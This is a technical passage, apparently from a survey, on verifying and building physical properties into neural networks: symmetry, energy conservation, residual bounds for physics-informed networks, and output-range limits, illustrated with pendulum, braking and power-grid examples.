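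*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the proof part of training. It computes an upper bound on how much the network could violate an inequality anywhere in each cell, then trains the network to reduce these bounds. When they all reach zero, the inequality holds throughout the domain. The paper applies this method to safety certificates for systems with random disturbances, but majoring points also use a guarantee over each whole cell as the training target.

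Monotone physics can sometimes avoid the exponential growth in the number of cells. Alavi and colleagues use it to prove that a whole system never enters an unsafe state. In a monotone system, raising the state or the disturbance never lowers the next state. If every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, checks at the corners of finitely many cells can cover a continuous range of states. Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator runs grows linearly with the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. They take the monotonicity from prior knowledge, such as physical laws, because their method has no access to the simulator's equations.

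## Symmetry between mirrored, rotated or shifted situations

Monotonicity compares a situation with a more demanding one. Symmetry compares it with an equally demanding one, such as the mirror image of the same road scene. If a transformation T of the input makes no difference to a physical quantity, an estimator f of that quantity should satisfy

f(Tx) = f(x)

for every input x in the operating domain. This is *invariance*. On a level road without wind, for example, a car needs the same distance to stop whether it is heading north or east, so an estimator that receives a compass heading should ignore it.

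A controller's output usually has to change along with the scene. *Equivariance* means that

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

where T′ is the matching transformation of the output. If a controller steers 5° left around a parked van, it should steer 5° right in the mirrored scene, so T′ flips the sign of the steering angle. The same holds for a motor that keeps a pendulum upright. The state x consists of the pendulum's angle from the vertical and its angular speed, and the torque u should satisfy u(−x) = −u(x). Mathematicians call such a function *odd*, and a function with f(−x) = f(x) *even*.

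*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) outlines the standard argument for mirror symmetry in controllers that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The argument assumes that a mirrored action in a mirrored state leads to the mirrored next state and earns the same reward. Every sequence of actions then has a mirrored sequence with the same total reward. So if steering 5° left is the single best action in one scene, steering 5° right is the best action in its mirror image.

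To state the property, the engineer has to specify what T does to every input. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this for a walking robot with 96 inputs in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Mirroring leaves a command to walk forward unchanged, reverses commands to step sideways or turn, and swaps readings from the left and right limbs. The robot's previous action is also an input, so the engineer has to mirror it too, or a correct controller would violate the property.

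### Checking a network against itself

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, check symmetry through the difference

H(x) = F(Tx) − T′F(x)

The property holds if H stays within a tolerance ε over the whole domain. The check needs two copies of the network, as in "How monotonicity is checked or built in", but here x determines the second input, Tx.

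Mirroring, swapping two inputs and rotating by a fixed angle are linear, and shifting by a fixed distance only adds a constant. A standard verifier can therefore treat the transformation T as an extra layer in front of the second copy of the network. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) generalises this by using small auxiliary networks to describe how the inputs are related.

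Here is a toy controller that steers around an obstacle. Its input p is the obstacle's sideways position, from −2 m (left) to 2 m (right). Its two outputs are scores for passing on the left and passing on the right:

L(p) = max(p + 2, 0)  and  R(p) = max(2.1 − p, 0)

The car takes the action with the higher score. Mirroring turns p into −p and swaps the actions, so exact symmetry requires L(−p) = R(p). Neither unit ever switches off in this range, which gives

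L(−p) − R(p) = (2 − p) − (2.1 − p) = −0.1

The scores are therefore symmetric within a tolerance of 0.1, but never exactly. With an obstacle 1 m to the right, the scores are 3 and 1.1, and the car passes on the left. With the obstacle 1 m to the left, the scores are 1 and 3.1, and the car passes on the right, as it should.

The problem arises when the obstacle is close to the centre. With the obstacle 3 cm to the right, the scores are 2.03 and 2.07, so the car passes on the right. With the obstacle 3 cm to the left, the scores are 1.97 and 2.13, and the car passes on the right again. Because the actions are discrete, an error of 0.1 in the scores has produced the wrong action rather than a slightly inaccurate one.

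A more workable property requires the mirrored action only when one score is clearly higher than the other. If mirroring changes each score by at most ε, it changes the difference between them by at most 2ε. A lead of more than 2ε, here 0.2, therefore guarantees the mirrored action. The lead in this example is 2p − 0.1, so the guarantee covers all obstacles except those between 5 cm left and 15 cm right of centre. The actual failures lie within 5 cm of the centre on either side.

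### Rotations need relaxations

A rotation by an angle α moves a point (x, y) to

(x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α)

For a single angle, the sine and cosine are fixed numbers. If the property has to hold for every angle in a range, they vary too, and most verifiers can't handle them directly. A *relaxation* encloses each curve between simpler functions that the verifier can handle. From 0 to 30°, for example, sin α lies between 0.954α and α, with α in radians. For an object 100 m ahead, these two lines allow sideways positions that differ by up to 2.4 m at the same angle. Some of those positions can't result from any rotation, so the verifier may report violations that can't occur. Over the first 10° alone, a similar pair of lines is at most 9 cm apart, so splitting the range makes the relaxation tighter.

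Rotating a camera image is harder, because each pixel's brightness varies with the angle in a complicated way. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) puts piecewise linear bounds on these variations that existing verifiers can use. Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have since built a faster and more precise tool, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certified geometric robustness*. Both methods check local invariance, meaning that a network still classifies a given image correctly after a small rotation, but not whether a steering command turns with the scene.

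Angles also cause trouble as inputs, because −180° and 180° are the same direction but very different numbers (see "What proved properties missed in aircraft collision avoidance").

### A quadrotor controller that failed the check

Proofs of symmetry for trained controllers seem to be rare. The closest case is in *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020), which examines a network trained to steer a quadrotor drone along a planned path. The network receives only the difference between the drone's actual and planned states. Moving the drone and the path together leaves that input unchanged, so shift symmetry holds without any check.

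Sibai and colleagues show with a counterexample that rotation symmetry does not hold. Some failure was inevitable because the network chooses among eight fixed combinations of pitch, roll and thrust, so the tilt it selects cannot rotate continuously with the scene.

They repaired the controller by adding one step before the network and one after it. The first step rotates the scene until the current segment of the path points in a standard direction, and the second rotates the network's command back. They then proved that any controller of this form is symmetric, whatever the network computes.

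The repair also made the drone's flight easier to verify. Segments of equal length become the same problem after rotation, so the tool can analyse one and reuse the result, which made verification of the quadrotor scenarios up to 13 times faster. The tool doesn't check that the vehicle's motion is symmetric. The user has to supply that as an assumption, and Sibai and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles may not satisfy it exactly.

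Duan and colleagues tried their method on an image network instead of a controller. They shifted images by one pixel in eight directions, and the network passed 85% of the tests. Most of the 58 failures were diagonal shifts. Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position, should respond to shifts symmetrically, but this network filled the missing pixels at the image's border with zeros, and the effect spread to the output.

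### Building symmetry in

Rewriting every input in a standard position, as in the quadrotor repair, also works for mirroring. If the obstacle is on the left, the system flips the scene, runs the network, and flips the steering command back, so the network only receives scenes with the obstacle on the right. The drawback is a jump in steering when the obstacle crosses the middle. If the network steers 5° left for an obstacle 1 cm to the right, the car steers 5° right for an obstacle 1 cm to the left, and a noisy sensor could make it alternate between the two.

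Averaging avoids the jump. For a pendulum controller f, the average of the original output and the mirrored one is

u(x) = ½[f(x) − f(−x)]

The function u(x) = ½[f(x) − f(−x)] is odd whatever f is, because replacing x with −x swaps the two terms and flips the sign. It is called the *odd part* of f, and ½[f(x) + f(−x)] is the *even part*. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) tests a pendulum formula from earlier work that ends in "+ 0.27", so it applies a torque of 0.27 even when the pendulum is upright and at rest. Taking the odd part removes the 0.27 and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. Averaging requires one run of the network per transformation, and averaging over 16 rotations guarantees symmetry only for rotations by multiples of 22.5°.

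Barber, Haile and Chen (2021), in *Physical Constraint Embedded Neural Networks for Inference and Noise Regulation*, compared this approach with a penalty for asymmetry. They trained small networks on noisy samples of a cosine, which is an even function. A plain network became more symmetric at first, then less symmetric as it fitted the noise. A network restricted to its even part stayed symmetric throughout. The penalty also worked well here but, like the monotonicity penalties, it only encourages symmetry.

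A third option is to make every layer equivariant by sharing weights. The simplest case is a pair of units that trade places when the input is mirrored:

u(p) = c·[max(wp + b, 0) − max(−wp + b, 0)]

The equation u(−p) = −u(p) holds whatever values training gives to w, b and c. Nie and colleagues built their walking robot's controller from layers with paired features like these.

A network built to be equivariant needs no verifier for that symmetry, although rounding leaves a small error. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), a planner built on an equivariant network deviated from exact symmetry by about 0.0000001, both before and after training. The same planner with an ordinary network deviated by 1.35.

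### Savings in data and accuracy

A symmetric network doesn't have to learn the same behaviour again for every mirrored or rotated version of a situation. Mazouz and colleagues measured the benefit on a ring of positions, which looks the same after each rotation, and on Rubik's cubes:

| Task | Ordinary network | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 5, training steps | 281 | 290 |
| Ring of 20, training steps | 1,444 | 617 |
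| Ring of 40, training steps | 177,334 | 2,157 |
| 3×3 cube, solved | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| 4×4 cube, solved | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| 5×5 cube, solved | 42.7% | 81.0% |

Symmetry made a large difference on the hard tasks but little on the easy ones. Rewriting each cube in a standard position worked slightly better than equivariant layers, reaching 97.0% on the 4×4 cube and 83.7% on the 5×5.

Unlike these puzzles, real robots are not perfectly symmetric. Even so, Nie and colleagues report that with their method, their robot followed speed commands up to 40% more accurately than with the best existing methods. Their experiments included a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

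The benefit depends on choosing the right transformation. *MIRROR* (2026) learned symmetries from recordings of a robot arm and averaged the controller's output over 16 rotations. Average success on four tasks rose from 80.5% to 85.1%. Controllers that used hand-designed symmetries did worse on average than a controller that used none.

### When the symmetry isn't really there

Wind breaks the symmetry between headings, because an aircraft landing into a headwind needs less runway than one landing with a tailwind. If wind is an input to the network, the engineer can restore the property by rotating the wind together with the aircraft. If it isn't, the property doesn't describe the real runway distance, and enforcing it won't help.

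Other asymmetries are harder to remove with a transformation. A single propeller tends to pull an aeroplane to one side at high power, so the pilot needs more rudder one way than the other. The mirrored aeroplane would need a propeller that turns in the opposite direction. A camera lens that is dirty on the left side also breaks mirror symmetry for a car's controller, and traffic rules are asymmetric by design. In each case a correct controller violates the idealised property.

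An engineer can test whether a symmetry holds before relying on it. *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning* (2026) does this for a network that predicts the stresses in a loaded material. The test mirrors a load and finds the most similar one among 40,000 recorded loads. In the five best matches, the mirrored load differed from the recorded one by 27–32%, but the mirrored stresses differed from the recorded ones by only 8.5–14%. Mirroring the stresses along the wrong axis gave differences of around 100%. This is good evidence for the symmetry, but not proof.

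A local asymmetry can do damage elsewhere if training assumes symmetry everywhere. In an example by Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, a robot's inputs include its own position and its goal but not an obstacle. After a 90° rotation, the supposedly equivalent action runs into the obstacle. The resulting error enters the robot's estimate of future reward, and from there it spreads to estimates for other states. If a single step is wrong by at most δ, the long-term estimate can be wrong by up to

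δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times δ.

Chang and colleagues train two predictors of the robot's next state, one symmetric and one unrestricted, and switch the symmetry off where the two predictions differ by an unusually large amount. This outperformed both strict and loosely enforced symmetry in their experiments. But the switch is learned, so any proof about the controller would have to include it.

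### Obstacles dead ahead

A symmetric situation can require an asymmetric action. An obstacle directly ahead looks the same when mirrored, so if the steering command must change sign whenever the scene is mirrored, it has to be zero, the only value equal to its own negative. The car then drives straight into the obstacle. Averaging "5° left" and "5° right" also gives straight ahead.

*Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) states the general result that a deterministic equivariant function can't select a best action unless at least one best action is unchanged by the input's own symmetries. *SWAP* (2026), which builds mirror symmetry into a parkour robot, handles ties by requiring mirrored choices in mirrored states. This settles a tie when the scene differs from its mirror image, but not when the two are identical.

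The simplest solution is a convention, such as the aviation rule that two aircraft meeting head-on both turn right. The symmetry property then has to exclude a strip around the tie, as in the toy example, and a separate property should require the controller to turn one way or the other inside that strip.

### Symmetric and wrong on both sides

A controller that never steers is perfectly odd, and the estimator that always answers 30 m is invariant under every transformation. More capable controllers can be symmetric and wrong too. Cyranka and colleagues distilled a trained pendulum network into short formulas, one of which is roughly

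u = −(8.04 sin θ + 2.50ω)·cos θ − 0.69 sin θ

where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular speed. Reversing θ and ω flips the sign of every term, so the formula is odd. But the researchers proved that the pendulum can get into a repeating motion that never settles upright, even in the simulator used for training. Because the pendulum is symmetric too, the mirror image of that motion is also possible.

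The formula with the 0.27 offset isn't odd, yet its average score in that simulator was better than those of two odd formulas (−150 compared with −207 and −165, where 0 is perfect), although scores varied widely between runs. It also had repeating motions of its own when the simulator's time step or method of calculation was changed.

Symmetry is more useful when combined with another property. If a verifier proves that a car steers at least 3° away from every obstacle on the right, exact mirror symmetry extends the proof to every obstacle on the left. If the symmetry only holds to within 0.5°, the guarantee for the left side drops to 2.5°.

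## Conservation and loss of energy

A conservation law relates a network's output to its own input. For example, a pendulum that swings without friction has the same energy now as it will have a tenth of a second later. If a network predicts the pendulum's next state from its current one, the energy E should satisfy

E(next state) = E(current state)

Trained networks almost never satisfy such an equation exactly. Training makes the average error small but not zero, and any error that changes the energy violates the equation. A ReLU network usually can't satisfy it even in principle, because its output is piecewise linear, whereas a conservation law such as the energy balance for braking describes a curve. The network can match that curve only at some points, so a verifier could refute the property with a counterexample in which the energy is off by a billionth of a joule.

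Engineers can instead use a tolerance, which lets the energy change by at most ε per prediction. If friction slows the pendulum, they can use an inequality:

E(next state) ≤ E(current state)

The inequality needs no tolerance as long as the real energy loss is larger than the network's error. But a pendulum hanging at rest has no energy to lose, so predicting a height even slightly too great violates the inequality.

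### The damped pendulum

*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* contains an early test of this inequality. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, at height h and turning at ω radians per second, the energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²

The network has 120 parameters. It receives the pendulum's position and angular velocity and predicts what both will be 0.1 seconds later. The researchers trained it on simulated swings of a pendulum half a metre long.

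Most verifiers can only bound weighted sums of a network's outputs, and ω² isn't one. Squaring the limits of the predicted ω would give a valid but very loose bound. If the current angular velocity lies between 2 and 3 rad/s, this bound can't rule out a prediction of 3 from a starting value of 2, even if the network never speeds the pendulum up.

The researchers used a *convex relaxation* of the curve ω², similar to the one for rotations, which an optimiser can search efficiently. They introduced a new variable s to stand for ω². For ω between a and b, it has to satisfy

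ω² ≤ s ≤ (a + b)ω − ab

The upper limit is the straight line between the two ends of the curve. The solver then searches the enlarged region for the largest energy gain. If it finds none, the property holds. If it finds one, this may be a false alarm in which s isn't the square of ω.

The line lies above the curve by at most (b − a)²/4. For angular velocities from 2 to 3 rad/s, this gap is at most 0.25, or about 0.03 J for a 1 kg pendulum of this length. For −3 to 3 rad/s, the maximum gap is 9, or 1.1 J, which equals the pendulum's entire kinetic energy at 3 rad/s. The method therefore works best on small regions.

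The researchers checked only a small box around each test state. At a radius of 0.02, the position can shift by about 1 cm in each direction and the angular velocity by 0.2 rad/s. The relaxation proved the property for 70.00% of the test points. A search over about 239,000 grid points found no violations for 73.98% but took about ten times as long. The paper calls this search exhaustive, although a grid can miss violations between its points. The network therefore gains energy somewhere near at least 26% of the test points. Some of these violations may involve impossible states, since a box around a point on the pendulum's circular path also contains points off the path.

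That network's training had included penalties for predicting the wrong energy and for gaining energy. The researchers also trained a plain network without them and compared the two at a radius of 0.06:

| | With energy penalties | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Test points verified | 64.16% | 34.53% |
| Average error after one step | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| Simulation of 200 steps | Stays close, comes to rest | Keeps swinging |

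The plain network was more accurate over one step but less accurate over 200, so an ordinary accuracy test would have led to the wrong choice of network for long predictions. This evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of networks and one plotted trajectory.

The percentages are also inconsistent. At radius 0.06 the paper reports a gap of 22.05 points between the grid search and the relaxation. Adding that to 64.16% gives 86.21%, which is higher than the 73.98% for the smaller boxes inside these ones. That is impossible, because the property can't hold in more of the large boxes than the small ones. The difference between the two networks is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

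A network that returns its input unchanged never gains energy, but it predicts a pendulum frozen in mid-swing.

### How small gains add up

To predict 200 steps ahead, the network must repeatedly take its own output as input. If a property allows an energy gain of ε per step, the total gain can reach 200ε. With ε = 0.01 J, this is 2 J, enough to lift a 1 kg weight by 20 cm.

An inequality without a tolerance avoids this, because if no step gains energy, neither does the whole sequence. But this is guaranteed only if every intermediate prediction lies in a region where the verifier has proved the property. Proofs around 64% of the test points leave gaps between and around the boxes, and the network may gain energy whenever a simulation enters a gap.

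### Certifying physics-informed networks

A property can rule out the frozen pendulum only if it describes how the system moves. Physical laws usually describe this with differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change. A *physics-informed neural network* takes a time and a place and outputs the value of a quantity at that point, such as the concentration of a pollutant in groundwater. Training penalizes the network at sampled points where its output doesn't satisfy the equation. The size of the mismatch is called the *residual*.

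For a car braking on a dry road, dv/dt = −μg, so the residual of a predicted speed v is dv/dt + μg. A constant predicted speed has a residual of 6.9 m/s², so even a loose limit on the residual would exclude it. A stop from 30 m/s takes 4.4 seconds. If a prediction starts at the right speed and its residual never exceeds 0.1 m/s² during the stop, the predicted speed is never wrong by more than 0.44 m/s, and the predicted braking distance is within 1 m of the correct one.

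Sampling can badly underestimate the largest residual. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested a published network for groundwater contamination. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points, but 21.09 among a million points.

The verifier ∂-CROWN proved that the squared residual is at most 21.34 throughout the domain. It computes linear bounds on the network's first and second derivatives and combines them into a bound on the residual. It then repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the proved bound is furthest from the sampled values. It also bounds the network's errors at the starting time and at the edges of the domain.

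The groundwater proof took about 28 days on a laptop. A network for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, took 13 minutes to train and more than three days to certify. The proved upper bound on its squared residual was 0.10, while the largest value found by sampling was 0.018.

The largest residual can be well above the average even in an easy problem. In a one-dimensional example from *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), the typical residual at the 50 training points was 0.019, and the proven upper bound for the whole interval was 0.077.

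### From a small residual to a small error

∂-CROWN doesn't bound the difference between the network's output and the true solution. Eiras and colleagues found that the two kinds of error tended to fall together as training progressed, but had no formal guarantee of this.

Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, convert one bound into the other. For an equation of the form dx/dt = F(x) over a time T, they prove that

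error ≤ e₀·e^(LT) + r·(e^(LT) − 1)/L

Here e₀ is the error at the start, r is the proved bound on the residual, and L is a bound on how fast F can change with x. In the braking example, F is constant, so we can let L approach zero. The second term then approaches r·T, which gives the 0.44 m/s above.

In other systems, the bound grows exponentially with T. With L = 5 and T = 2, a residual of 0.001 allows an error of up to 4.4, and Mukherjee and colleagues call such a bound "practically useless". For an undamped pendulum half a metre long, L is at least 4.4 per second, so e^(LT) would exceed 10³⁸ over the 20 seconds of the 200-step simulation. The formula assumes that errors always grow at the fastest possible rate, but friction eventually brings a real pendulum to rest from almost any starting state.

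Estimating L separately over short time intervals gives better results. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test problem, over one unit of time. In the easiest version, the proved limits were about 0.017 and the measured error was 0.0003. In the hardest, one of the two limits rose to 0.23, about 190 times the measured error.

Errors are easier to bound in problems without time because they can't build up from one moment to the next. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) bound the error for the Poisson equation, which can describe steady temperatures along a rod. On an interval of length 1, the error is at most the error at the ends plus one eighth of the largest residual. A largest residual of 0.077 would add at most 0.01. For a two-dimensional Poisson problem, Mukherjee and colleagues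 proved an error limit of 0.0040, about twice the measured error of 0.0018.

Hsiang and colleagues work with *neural operators*, networks that take a function as input, such as the heat supplied along the rod, and return the whole solution. A verifier that checks only grid points can miss a disturbance that is zero at every grid point but changes the true output everywhere. Their method also bounds the values between grid points. Each of their experiments took at most a few hours on one graphics processor. But each residual proof covers a single input function, so a different heat supply needs a new proof. For their largest network, a weather model with 572.5 million parameters, they certified a limit on regional temperature rather than on the model's violation of a physical law.

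*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids the exponential formula by training two more networks, which provide a lower and an upper curve around the prediction. The upper curve has to start at or above the correct value and always rise at least as fast as the equation requires at the curve's current value. The true solution then can't cross it. The reverse argument applies to the lower curve, so the distance between the curves limits the error.

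Tanaka and Yatabe check these conditions with intervals and always round the endpoints outwards, so the proof accounts for the rounding errors that most verifiers ignore. Their method covers only one equation for one changing quantity, so it doesn't cover a pendulum, whose angle and angular velocity both change and affect each other.

Other recent work refines the error limits. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) argues that certification needs a lower limit on the error as well as an upper one. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) separates the error at a chosen point into several parts, including the error from approximating a continuous equation on a mesh. All these methods measure how far the network's output is from the equation's solution, so they can't detect a mistake in the equation itself.

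### Layers that enforce a balance exactly

If a balance only involves sums, engineers can build it into the network. Suppose three outputs must add up to 100. The network predicts the first two, and a fixed final layer subtracts them from 100 to get the third. The total is then correct for every input, apart from rounding, so engineers don't need a verifier to check it.

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) applies conservation laws to a neural network for a climate model. The network predicts how clouds and rising air redistribute heat and water in a column of the atmosphere. It has 304 inputs and more than 200 outputs, and it must satisfy four balances, one each for energy and water and two for different kinds of radiation. Small violations matter because a climate simulation runs for decades. The energy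 an unconstrained network creates by mistake could exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases.

The constrained network satisfied the balances to about a billionth of a percent, and its average squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. Beucler and colleagues also tried penalizing violations, and found that a heavier penalty reduced them but made the predictions less accurate.

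Individual outputs can be wrong even when their total is correct. If the true values are 50, 30 and 20 and the network predicts 53 and 31 for the first two, the final layer returns 16 for the third, whose error is the sum of the other two. Beucler and colleagues found systematically larger errors in the outputs they calculated by subtraction. Giving those outputs more weight in training reduced the problem. Subtraction can also produce impossible values. Predictions of 60 and 45 would leave −5, which a quantity like rainfall can't be.

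Enforcing the energy balance improved predictions of its combined heating term, but not of that term's individual components. It also didn't ensure good predictions in a climate warmer than the one in the training data.

### Networks that conserve an energy of their own

The pendulum's energy isn't a simple sum of outputs, so it needs a different design. A *Hamiltonian neural network*, which *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, doesn't predict motion directly. It learns a single function Ĥ of position q and momentum p, which plays the role of the energy. The motion follows from its slopes:

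dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q

The rate of change of Ĥ is then

(∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) + (∂Ĥ/∂p)(−∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

So Ĥ stays constant over time whatever the network has learned. But Ĥ is only an estimate of the true energy, which can still drift. The guarantee also holds if the network learns an Ĥ that has the same value in every state. Such an Ĥ has no slope, so the pendulum is frozen again. And because Ĥ can never fall, this design doesn't suit a pendulum with friction.

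In the original experiments, the Hamiltonian design reduced the energy error for an ideal spring from 0.170 to 0.0004, but only from 0.042 to 0.025 for an ideal pendulum. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) later questioned whether the design was responsible for better energy conservation. Across several systems, the energy error depended on how accurately a network predicted the motion, and networks with similar accuracy had similar energy errors whether or not they were Hamiltonian.

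*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) compared the two designs on a frictionless pendulum, using the same data, almost the same number of parameters and the same numerical method for computing the motion. The table gives averages over five training runs, in units of 0.0001. A time of 100 is about 16 swings.

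| Time | Energy drift, ordinary | Energy drift, Hamiltonian | Typical motion error, ordinary | Typical motion error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 18.8 | 2.2 | 38 | 30 |
| 100 | 90.8 | 2.2 | 591 | 149 |

The ordinary network's energy error kept growing, while the Hamiltonian network's levelled off at about the size of the largest error in its learned energy function. The Hamiltonian network's motion error still grew 18-fold between times 5 and 100. A predicted pendulum can have the right energy but be at the wrong point in its swing, because conserving energy doesn't determine the timing. In this test, at least, energy error and motion error didn't rise together, although the 2022 results might suggest that they would.

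The Hamiltonian network's advantage has limits. With only eight training trajectories, the ordinary network was about twice as accurate as the Hamiltonian one. For a planet orbiting a star, the Hamiltonian network's energy drift at time 10 was one-eighth of the ordinary network's but was still growing.

The drift also depends on the method used to compute the motion. Kemunto and colleagues tried a popular energy-preserving method, which requires an energy function that splits into one part for position and one for momentum. The true pendulum's energy splits this way, but nothing forced the learned Ĥ to. With this method, the drift at time 100 for the same trained network was about 2.7 times larger than with the general-purpose method.

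## Physically possible output ranges

Rainfall can't be negative, and a robot arm can't reach a point beyond its own length. Limits like these mean that the output should stay between two numbers for every input in the operating domain. This simple property was the first that researchers checked automatically (see "Why robustness came first").

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network that takes the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm and predicts one coordinate of its tip. In all 141 training examples this coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35 m, the region they considered safe, so they required every prediction to stay there. The network had only three hidden units and a typical error of 2.4 cm. The tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 m, and they found an input for which the prediction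 fell outside ±0.55 m.

Their method encloses each unit's S-shaped activation curve in a staircase of boxes. If a counterexample is a false alarm, the program narrows the boxes and tries again. For one check, the solver took 0.13 seconds with boxes 0.5 wide, 30 seconds at a width of 0.05, and 27 hours at 0.005.

The false alarms were useful for training. At one of them, the network predicted 0.484 m where the correct value was 0.17 m. After adding that point to the training data and retraining, Pulina and Tacchella could prove that the output stayed within ±0.40 m. Adding a second point narrowed the range to ±0.355 m. When they instead added one random point to the original data, the ten resulting networks had ranges from ±0.47 to ±0.60 m.

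### How a verifier computes the range

Suppose a small network sets the output of a generator, in megawatts, from the local demand p:

G(p) = max(p − 60, 0) − max(p − 80, 0) + 30

Demand varies from 60 to 100 MW, and the generator can produce 30 to 50 MW. The network's output stays within the generator's limits, because it rises from 30 to 50 MW as demand goes from 60 to 80 MW, then stays at 50 MW.

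Interval propagation gives a much wider range because, as in "Exact search and fast bounds", it doesn't account for both units receiving the same input. The first unit outputs 0 to 40 and the second 0 to 20, so the bounds on the network's output are 0 − 20 + 30 = 10 and 40 − 0 + 30 = 70.

Linear bound propagation keeps p in the calculation. For the lower end, the verifier replaces the second unit with a line that is never below it, (p − 60)/2. This gives G(p) ≥ 30 + (p − 60)/2, which is at least 30. For the upper end, it uses a line that is never above the second unit, α(p − 80), where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the upper bound is still 70. With α = 1, p cancels out and the bound is exactly 50.

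The slope therefore determines whether the proof succeeds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes how α-CROWN, a widely used method, sets it. α-CROWN first computes an interval for each layer, then traces linear bounds back from the output to the input, and adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2019) instead simplify the network first, replacing it with a smaller one whose weights are intervals and whose output range encloses the original's.

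### Limits that depend on the input

The generator's limits are the same for every demand, but the lower limit on a braking distance depends on speed. Excluding reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, which is shortest when the friction coefficient μ is as high as physically possible. Taking that maximum to be 1, about the best that ordinary tyres achieve on a dry road, the limit is 20.4 m at 20 m/s and 45.9 m at 30 m/s.

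This limit applies on every level road, including roads whose friction the car doesn't know. (Air resistance or an uphill slope can stop a car slightly sooner, so an engineer who wants a strict limit has to allow for them.)

The engineer can keep the condition linear by replacing the curve v²/(2g) with the straight line through its two ends, 2.55v − 30.6. This line is at most 1.3 m above the curve and never below it, so an estimator that stays above the line also satisfies the physical limit.

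The limit is weak because it assumes the best possible road. An estimate of 46 m for braking from 30 m/s passes the check, but braking on the wet road with μ = 0.4 takes 114.8 m. Only a comparison with a reference model, as in "Proving that a network never underestimates the braking distance", can rule out such errors.

### Limits on how fast the output changes

An output can stay within its range and still change too fast. If demand rises from 60 to 65 MW between two decisions, the toy network raises the generator's output from 30 to 35 MW. Both values are possible, but a generator that can add only 3 MW in that time can't make that change.

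Physics limits how quickly braking distance can change. Friction can change a car's speed by at most μg each second, and each additional m/s adds about v/(μg) to the braking distance. Multiplying the two cancels μ, so the distance changes by at most about v metres per second. At 30 m/s, with a reading every 0.1 seconds, the limit is about 3 m between readings, whatever the road's friction. A jump of 20 m would normally indicate an estimator error. But if the car drives from the dry road onto the wet one, the correct braking distance jumps from 65.6 to 114.8 m. The property should therefore apply only when friction is the same in both readings.

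A verifier can check this with two copies of the network whose inputs are one reading apart. It can also bound a Lipschitz constant for the network's output, as LipVor does for the network's slope. Leofante and colleagues note that Pulina and Tacchella extended their own method to a sensitivity property of this kind in 2012.

In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) use such a bound for a network that predicts the voltages in a power grid. They trained it only on the intact grid. To predict the voltages after a line fails, they change the network's input to imitate the failure, run the network, use its predicted voltages to correct the input, and repeat. The predictions settle on one answer if the network's output is not too sensitive to its input. They certified that this happens for every single-line failure they tested on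 a standard test grid with 118 buses (points where lines, generators or consumers connect).

### The worst violations in power grids

Grid operators use a calculation called optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without exceeding the limits of generators and power lines. They have to repeat it for many scenarios, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate it faster. The settings a network predicts may exceed a generator's capacity or overload a line.

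Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed how bad these violations can get. For a generator with limits p_min and p_max, and a predicted output p, the violation is

max(p − p_max, p_min − p, 0)

They used the mixed-integer encoding from "Exact search and fast bounds", but had the solver find the largest violation instead of answering yes or no. Line limits depend on the input, because generation and demand together determine the flow on a line. In the simplified "DC" version of the problem, which assumes constant voltage magnitudes, that relationship is linear, so the same solver can handle it.

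Each network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and each load could vary independently from 60 to 100% of its maximum. The table shows the largest violations in the 100,000 training and test examples, and the largest anywhere in the domain. Each figure is an average over five networks.

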